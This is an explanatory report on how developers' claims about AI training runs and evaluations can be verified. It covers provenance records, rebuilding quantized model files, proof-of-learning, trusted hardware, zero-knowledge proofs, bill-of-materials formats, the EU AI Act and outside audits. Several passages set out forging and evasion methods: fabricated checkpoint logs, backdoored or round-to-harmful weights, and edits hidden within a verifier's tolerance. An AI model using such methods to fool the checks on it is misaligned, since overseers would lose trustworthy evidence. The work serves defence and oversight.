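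SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a type of claim for software builds. It separates *external parameters*, which the person requesting the build supplies, from *internal parameters*, which the build system sets. If a training service used this format, a β typed on the command line would be external and the service's choice of machine would be internal. Verifiers should compare the external parameters with the values they expected, because a user could have entered anything. They already trust the build system, so they need its internal parameters mainly when they investigate a fault.

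At SLSA's strictest build level, the list of external parameters must be complete, and the build system must keep the signing key out of reach of the user's code. The system must also prevent one build from affecting the next, which should rule out an environment variable left over from last week's test. These requirements make the record much more credible than one the experimenter wrote and signed. But if the user's code raises β at step 1,000, the record identifies only the code that made the change and does not list the change among the parameters.

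SLSA has general-purpose fields for inputs and parameters but does not specify which settings matter for a given kind of model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined specifications for signing and describing models, including a draft at the internet standards body IETF, and found that none requires enough detail to repeat the rounding of a model's weights, a very common operation.

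### Can a stranger rebuild the file that people run?

People who run a language model on their own computer usually download a *quantized* copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. Often a third party makes this copy with the open-source program llama.cpp and publishes it in the program's GGUF format. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The third party can sign the quantized copy, but could just as easily sign one with a hidden backdoor.

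A verifier can connect the two files by *re-derivation*, which means repeating the rounding from its recorded inputs and checking whether the new file's hash matches the published one. To find out how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, the researchers looked for the full-precision weights, the version of the rounding program, any calibration data, and the program's build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four.

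This result of zero concerns disclosure, and it was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen gave the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories, on a generous count that includes weights published with the parent model. Missing disclosure does not show that a file was tampered with or that it can't be reproduced. A verifier may guess the missing settings and accept the file if its hash matches, and they found at least three files that pass this way.

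They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher. They matched one using only what the model cards disclosed. With two further pieces of information, they matched seven on x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers, and five on Arm processors.

The missing information included the number format of each tensor (block of weights). The label `Q4_K_M` suggests a standard mixture of formats, but in three of the models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A verifier can copy the actual formats from the published file's header.

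The other missing item was a compiler setting called *floating-point contraction*. It lets the processor calculate a × b + c in one operation that rounds once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate operations round the product to 1.02 and give zero, while contraction gives 0.0001. When llama.cpp looks for the best scale for a block of weights, such small differences can make it choose a different scale if two are almost equally good, which changes the stored numbers.

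In a separate test, Liu and Tsai compared default builds for the two processor types. The outputs matched for one of four number formats, and for all four once they turned contraction off. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference within the margin of error.

One file never matched, even after the researchers tried six builds. It came from an older llama.cpp release, whose results also depend on the instruction set of the machine that compiled it. Recomputing the calibration data from the same text did not work either. For one model, it gave slightly different values, which changed 141 of the rounded model's 335 tensors. A record therefore needs a hash of the exact calibration file, and the publisher has to make that file available.

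A verifier who cannot get an exact match has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a cheater can hide changes within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as differences between honest builds. They also made a targeted edit that passed their statistical tests but caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact comparison would detect either change because the hash would differ.

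An exact match between a rebuilt file and the published one shows that the publisher followed the recipe, but the recipe may be bad. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) reports that seven model files in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, solved almost none of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five, and all matched the published versions tensor for tensor. The publisher had rounded the weights of small models to very few bits without calibration. For one model, adding calibration data at three of the failing precision levels raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

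### Re-running segments between checkpoints

Re-deriving a trained model takes another training run, not just one conversion as with a quantized file. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, also called proof-of-learning, for showing who trained a model. It lets a verifier check the training without repeating most of it. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

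Repeating a segment of the run can also test a recorded setting. If the record gives the penalty coefficient β as 0.04 but the run used zero, repeating a segment with 0.04 should produce different weights. The error affects nearly every segment, so checking a few would be enough to expose it, provided that the penalty changes the weights by more than the tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because two repetitions on different hardware rarely give identical weights, even with the same settings. The check could therefore miss an error when the recorded β is very small.

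Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log takes at least as much work as training the model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). One of their attacks exploits the error that the verifier tolerates when repeating a segment of training. Suppose the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.1, and a forger has a finished model whose weights lie at distance 5 from a plausible starting point. The forger invents 100 intermediate checkpoints, each 0.05 from the last, and alters the data so that training on it barely moves the weights. Any segment the verifier repeats then ends within 0.1 of the invented checkpoint.

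Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack works only when the verifier chooses long segments and a loose tolerance. They then built attacks that need less computation and work across the verifier's settings. The original method checks the segments with the largest changes in the weights, and they found that a forger who knows this rule can steer the verifier towards segments that will pass. Fang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original method, concluded that nobody can make it provably secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

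Choosing segments at random, after the developer can no longer change them, removes the selection flaw. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer publishes one Merkle root for the checkpoints of each pass through the data, and the verifier then repeats segments drawn at random. The chance of catching a forger depends on the number of segments drawn, as it did for random samples of episodes. Repeating 30 segments gives a 96% chance of catching a forger who fabricated a tenth of the run. But if only one of a run's 1,000 segments is false, the verifier has to repeat 950 of them for a 95% chance.

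Nguyen and colleagues also tried to recognise false runs from statistics of the gradients, without repeating any training. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that replayed genuine statistics. Their experiments used models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once. Most of that went to the verifier's own reference run, while repeating the segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The computation needed to verify a large language model, and the reliability of the result, are unknown.

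### Repeating a run exactly

An auditor who can reproduce the weights to the last bit doesn't need to allow a margin of error, which a forger could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across three types of Nvidia GPU. Their program calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Results can still differ when a value is near a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999999 and another gets 2.5000001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs whether such values were rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

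The auditor then repeats the whole run and compares Merkle roots. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of the run just before that checkpoint.

For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, the rounding log took up about 18 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step as proof-of-learning would. The researchers report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main weaknesses are that the auditor needs the data and enough computing power to repeat the whole training run, and that the researchers did not extend the method to training spread over many machines.

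*OPEN-1B* shows that the training of a model with 1.61 billion weights on a cluster can be repeated exactly. Its developers at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every addition on all supported hardware, which slows the computation somewhat. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of GPUs. An auditor can repeat a single step on one Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the result bit for bit. Many volunteers could together verify the whole run, but only if they repeat every step. The approach also requires the developer to publish the data, the code and the checkpoints, which companies with closed models are unlikely to do.

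The slowdown from making training exactly reproducible may shrink. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, that gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. However, 4-bit arithmetic is normally faster than 16-bit, so this comparison does not show how much exact reproducibility itself slows training.

Repeating an evaluation takes far less compute than repeating a training run, but the results can still vary with the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers on different GPUs even with the same weights, prompts and software, and with no random sampling. If an auditor gets a slightly different score, the original was not necessarily misreported.

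### Hardware that signs what it ran

Re-running requires the developer to show the auditor its weights. *Trusted execution environments*, which are sealed areas of a computer with encrypted memory, avoid this. Even the machine's owner should not be able to see or change what happens inside. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the sealed area and signs that hash with a key that nobody should be able to extract.

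*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an environment for safety tests. The developer submits the encrypted model, the auditor submits the encrypted test program and questions, and neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, program and questions. This supports the premise that the values came from the run itself.

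Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, rounded to 4 bits, in a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about twice as much as the same test on equivalent processors without the sealed environment. An ordinary GPU running the model at 16 bits cost $0.12, about 48 times less than the prototype. The researchers report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ratio for the unsealed processors. The prototype was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. They expect a version on GPUs with trusted hardware to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

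The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have broken several kinds of trusted hardware, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

A correct attestation also covers only what the hardware measured. If the program ignores the `kl_beta` setting, the hardware will still correctly sign that this program ran with this configuration file. Someone has to read or test the program to discover that it applied no KL penalty. Similarly, hashes of a model and a test program do not show whether the surrounding network was closed, unless the hardware also measured whatever enforces that.

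### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to show, without revealing secret data, that a calculation on that data gave a stated result. It doesn't rely on a hardware maker or on an auditor with access to the weights. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model with a stated β on a stated dataset.

Proving every training step is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single step for VGG-11, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for the same system on a simplified VGG-11 with 10 million weights. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run of 3,000 steps would take about a month. Proving is much faster when only a small add-on to a model is trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for its smallest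 add-on, or 14 hours for 3,000 steps.

Liang and colleagues made proofs about language models manageable by proving a model's test score. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, which works like a hash and fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve on them. Because the weights are fixed before the questions are known, the developer can't train the model to pass that particular test.

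Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. These times cover the main operations, which the researchers measured separately. The proof is for a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, and the copy's score may differ slightly from that of the model in use.

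Such a proof does not depend on how the developer trained the model. It could support a claim that the model refuses certain requests, but it would be equally valid whether β was 0.04 or zero, and whether or not graders read the chain of thought.

### A true record of the wrong run

A dishonest developer could publish an accurate record of a harmless run, pass every check, and then sell a different model. None of the methods prevents this unless something connects the record to the model that people use.

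Users who download a model can check that it came from the recorded run by comparing the hash of their file with the recorded hash of the weights that the run produced. If somebody has quantized the model since, users also need a record of that conversion. Re-deriving the quantized weights can confirm the conversion, but cannot establish that the original weights were safe. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which a publisher prepares full-precision weights that behave well until somebody rounds them. Honest rounding then produces the harmful model, even though the hashes match.

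Most large models go through several training runs, so the weights at the end of each recorded run should have the same hash as those at the start of the next. If a developer leaves out a run in the middle, the hashes on either side won't match. The developer could invent a record to fill the gap, but that record would have to match the results a verifier gets by repeating segments of the run it describes.

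Users of an API never see the weights. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model that answers users also runs inside trusted hardware, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model's hash and the audit score. This statement would also reveal an accidental mix-up of model versions. Without such hardware, outsiders can only compare the answers statistically, which can miss a closely related substitute. Even a matching model may run without the misuse classifiers that were on during the test, so the signed statement has to cover the serving program as well.

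Undisclosed runs are the hardest to rule out. A developer can log each evaluation before it starts and again when it ends. The 20 attempts at the noisy safety test would then leave 20 opening entries, and readers could ask about the 19 without published results. Nguyen and colleagues' ledger similarly keeps every attempt that a scientist submits, including rejected ones, but not the experiments that came before a submission.

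A developer can hide a run by not logging it, so evidence of such a run has to come from outside the record, for instance from the computing power it used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the computing power they use. If the declared runs account for only half of a developer's processor time, an inspector has a reason to ask about the rest. An evaluation uses so much less computing power than a large training run that this method could easily miss it.

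## What standards, laws and contracts require

A developer can keep even a complete record of its runs private unless a law, a customer or an agreement with an outside inspector requires disclosure. How much such a requirement achieves depends on whether it calls for a description of the settings, written by a person, or a record of them, written by the program during the run. It also depends on whether anyone has to check what is disclosed and who may see it. Most formats and rules in 2026 accept a description.

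### Fields for training settings in three formats

Software companies use component lists, called bills of materials, for tasks such as finding which of their products contain a faulty library. Two open formats for such lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover machine-learning models.

In version 3.0.1 of SPDX, the AI profile (the group of fields for models) has two places for training settings. The first, `hyperparameter`, takes pairs of names and values. An example from SPDX gives `epoch`, the number of passes through the training data, as 100. The SPDX page *hyperparameter* defines hyperparameters as settings "defined before the training process", so the field holds declared values or, at best, resolved ones. In the earlier example run `math-0417`, the KL penalty began at step 1,000, so an entry that followed the definition would give its coefficient, β, as 0. Someone could type the whole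 schedule into the value, but the entry has no separate fields for the steps a value covers, what it acts on or where it came from.

The second place is a free-text field, which should explain the training process, including the data, algorithms and techniques, according to SPDX's *informationAboutTraining*. A package can have at most one such field, as ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows. The change at step 1,000 would fit here, but a program can't reliably compare two prose descriptions.

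The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile concern only licences. Each AI package needs exactly one "declared" licence, the one its author stated, and exactly one "concluded" licence, the one the person preparing the document settled on. A file can therefore satisfy these rules without containing any training settings. SPDX separates claims from findings for licences but not for hyperparameters. A "concluded" value for a hyperparameter such as β would come from measurements during the run. The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 5962 also includes the AI profile.

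CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software-security organisation, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 a formal standard. CycloneDX records hyperparameters in properties whose names begin with `cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:`. The official list of names, CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, defines hyperparameters as settings that determine how a model is structured and loaded into memory. Most of the names therefore describe the model's architecture, such as its number of layers or vocabulary size, and none is for the learning rate or a KL coefficient.

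Any other setting goes under `_undefined:<NAME>`, with a name the user chooses. One team might enter β as `_undefined:beta` and another as `_undefined:kl_beta`, and software that matched entries by name would not recognize them as the same setting. The taxonomy's own examples contain similar mismatches. It defines `tune_method` for the way developers adapted a model, but one example uses `tuning_method`. Another example puts the number of layers under `parameter` instead of `hyperparameter`. A program that looked up the official names would miss these entries, just as the training program ignored the misspelled `kl_beta`.

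A better place for a run record is the `formulation` object, which describes how the product was made. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) shows how to list the training libraries, the GPUs and a software image identified by its hash, followed by a workflow of tasks with their steps, inputs and outputs. A team could attach the resolved configuration as an input and the log of applied values as an output. The guide does not require either, and the model-card example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes no training settings.

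The guide's sample training list also gives inconsistent versions of NCCL, a library that GPUs use to exchange data. The entry lists the version as 2.19.3, but its identifier contains 2.29.2.

CycloneDX expected to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval to follow in December. The new version will distinguish an AI agent's *declared* behaviour (what it may do) from its *observed* behaviour (what the delivered system does). Each claim will include its author, method, evidence and level of confidence, so that a supplier's conclusion and an auditor's can both be recorded. This resembles the distinction between declared and effective configurations, but the announcement applies it to delivered systems and does not mention training settings.

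The third format is one person's draft, submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a chain of signed statements about a model's training data, weights, quantization and deployment, and about each answer it gives. Each statement contains the hash of the previous one. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and this one's stated expiry date was 2 October 2026.

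The statement about the weights has no field for hyperparameters. Its `training_run_id`, for example `run-2026-q1-final`, is a label. The signature ties the weights to that label, but a reader needs the run's own record to learn how the run was configured. Adding a field with the record's hash would tie the weights to that record. The deployment statement similarly identifies the weights and the hardware but has no field for safeguards such as misuse classifiers. Liu and Tsai point to another gap, in the statement about quantization. A hash of the program that rounded the weights identifies that program, but a verifier can't learn from the hash how to build an equivalent one on another machine.

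| Format | Where training settings go | Level of the value | Check on the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0.1 | `hyperparameter` and `informationAboutTraining` | Declared | None required |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | `hyperparameter` properties and `formulation` | Declared, unless the team attaches a log | None required |
| Sharif's draft | No field; `training_run_id` names the run | Label | None; recipients can check signatures and hashes |

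Producers have to supply a bill of materials, whatever its format, only when a customer or a law requires it. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 other organisations published a new baseline for bills of materials, which also applies to AI systems. It raises the number of minimum data fields from seven to 17, adding signatures, component hashes and a record of how the producer generated the file. The baseline is not legally binding, and it includes no test of whether a file lists every component (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*).

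### Certificates and voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as a standard under which auditors check whether management processes exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products.

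Such an audit could establish that a company has a procedure for recording its training settings, but not that β was 0.04 in a particular run. Anthropic's certificate dates from 2025, yet the company's reward code still received chains of thought while it was training later models. A company can have a sound documented process and still misconfigure a training environment, so this error did not make the certificate false.

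Other existing standards don't cover the code that applies a setting. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, defines the access that outside evaluators need to a model, its data and its documentation. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator with only that access could read that a KL penalty was on but couldn't check whether its gradient had been cut off. A proposed scale of assurance levels would go further, giving auditors deep access for months from its second level up and letting them interview staff about how processes work in practice.

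US banking regulators have long expected banks to document their models and keep a log of material problems. They revised their guidance in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these models are new and changing fast. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the development methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing resources, and the training data and techniques. As with the NeurIPS checklist, someone who is mistaken about the settings could supply nearly all of this in good faith.

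One item in Annex IV requires the provider to include its test logs, along with test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". This requirement is stronger than the rest of the list because a log written by the test program can show that a description is mistaken. Annex IV has no equivalent requirement for training logs.

Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, although an outside body must assess some biometric systems. National authorities can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code, but the public has no general right to see either.

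Articles 12 and 19 also concern logs, but only those of a system in use. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Such a log might help an investigator find out when a recruiter used the software and what went wrong, but it would not show whether training had used a β of 0.04 or zero. Sharif presents the draft's whole chain as evidence for Article 12. The signatures on individual answers fit that article, but the statements about training data and weights belong with the documentation under Article 11.

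The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to document the training and testing process and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI calls for the training methods, the design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing power, training time and energy used. It also mentions "the relevance of the different parameters", which is an explanation of what they do, not a list of their values. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the Act classes them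 as posing systemic risk. If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, with access through an API or to the source code. This discretionary power is the closest the Act comes to checking the effective configuration.

US states have started to regulate AI developers too. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2026 measures from New York and Illinois among the rules leading companies to adopt more formal processes.

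### A receipt for each evaluation

Contracts can be more specific than laws because the customer knows which test it is paying for. After the misconfigured evaluations of 2026, a commentary in SC Media proposed that testing companies give their customers a dated record, or receipt, for every run. The receipt would include:

- the version of the test environment or harness (the software that sets up and runs the test);
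- the effective network-access policy;
- the list of targets;
- the configuration of the model and its safeguards;
- whether the customer shared the environment with others;
- an identifier for the stored evidence.

The word "effective" matters most here because a receipt that copied the intended policy would have contained the false entry "no internet access" for the runs with an open connection. The entry is useful only if a program tried to reach the internet from inside the test machine and recorded the result.

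Two contract terms would make use of the receipts. The first would require the evaluator to notify customers of any serious defect in an environment used for their runs, even if the evaluator found it while testing for someone else. Ordinary incident clauses cover only a customer's own engagement, so they wouldn't require this notice. The notice would give the affected run numbers and dates, the control that failed, any activity on outside networks, and which evidence the evaluator had examined and which it hadn't.

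The second term is a right to have past runs checked for a configuration later found to be faulty. Suppose an evaluator learns in October that version 3.2 of its harness left connections open. If every receipt contains the version, the evaluator can find the affected runs with one search. But if an engineer opened the firewall on 4 May without changing the version number, the evaluator can't identify the affected runs by version and needs the network policy recorded for each run. Without receipts, staff have to reconstruct these settings from logs that may have expired, and the team that ran the tests may not be the team that managed the harness.

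The proposal covers disclosure well, since each customer would learn about its own runs without seeing anyone else's data. It is weaker on verification because the evaluator still writes the receipt. SC Media's commentator doesn't report that any company has adopted these terms.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a developer's records only on terms that the developer accepts. OpenAI tried one set of terms with METR and Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, where they worked on company-issued devices that never left the building.

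This access was, in principle, deep enough to trace a setting from a configuration file to the code that applies it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

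A reader of the summary therefore can't tell whether something was left out to protect a trade secret or to hide an embarrassing fact. A list of the removed topics, without details, would show readers where evidence is missing while revealing little of commercial value.

Payment and business ties raise a separate problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", and that those at Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for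 access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

### Asking staff to explain their experiments

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which an outside auditor picks a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the staff responsible for it. The audit is meant to show whether anyone understands work that AI systems increasingly carry out.

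The auditor first studies the code, the training setup and the results without telling the team. The meeting is called at short notice, so that nobody has time to study for it, and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person has to show a thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the behaviour of the code and the decisions made. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know.

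If the team fails, the company has to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the team can demonstrate the missing knowledge. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything. The company's management and oversight bodies would receive the report, and the public might get a redacted copy.

If work were selected at random, a modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of all pieces of work, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. As with random samples of episodes, this assumes that the failures are independent.

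Bodkin and colleagues support their case with a study of code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI involvement, and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that people read new code less closely, which would make a lost setting harder to notice. But comments are an indirect measure of attention, and the researchers acknowledge that open-source work differs from work inside the leading companies.

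The proposed audits could miss a wrong setting. An engineer may understand a KL penalty perfectly and explain why the team chose a β of 0.04, but not know that the program used zero. That engineer would pass an audit of the design. The auditor would discover the mistake only by asking how the team knows that the penalty took effect, and not accepting the configuration file as an answer. That question would fit easily into the meeting, because auditors already ask how the team obtained its results. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and the researchers call their grading rules immature.

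### The dispute over required disclosure

AI companies object to deeper access mainly because of confidentiality. The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators working inside could carry proprietary information to rivals. The concern is reasonable, since a full run record would show a competitor how to train a similar model. This is a reason to avoid publishing records, but developers could still keep them and show them to an inspector. A developer could keep each record private and publish only its hash at the time of the run.

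Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. Programs can write most of a run record, so the main cost is staff time. If four people attended each of 17 ninety-minute comprehension audits in a quarter, the meetings would take about 100 staff hours. The auditors' preparation would take much longer, because they have to understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues concede that there are too few qualified people to extend such audits easily beyond the leading companies. A small developer would have the same trouble finding qualified people under any rule that required expert inspection.

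The worry about box-ticking has the most evidence. A file can meet SPDX's conformance rules for AI without mentioning training, and a company can hold an ISO certificate while its reward code reads data it shouldn't. Adding compulsory fields would mostly produce more declared values, copied from the same faulty configuration files. A shorter list of safety-relevant settings, each with evidence from the run, would be harder to fill in mechanically.

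Those who favour outside checks argue that a company can report only what it knows. If a law had required Anthropic to state whether its graders could see chains of thought, the company would have wrongly but sincerely answered no, and the regulator would have believed it. Anthropic's own search also missed its fourth hacking incident. But OpenAI's scan of its graders suggests that a company can check itself effectively when it builds a tool for the purpose. Requiring companies to run such checks and show the results to an outsider would therefore achieve more than requiring them to disclose settings.

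It is unresolved who would perform that inspection. Bodkin and colleagues regard compulsory audits by an auditor the company cannot choose as a strong protection against conflicts of interest. Hadfield and Clark have separately called for governments to license private bodies that would verify developers' compliance. Auditors now depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and there are so few leading developers that an auditor who offends one could lose a large part of the market.
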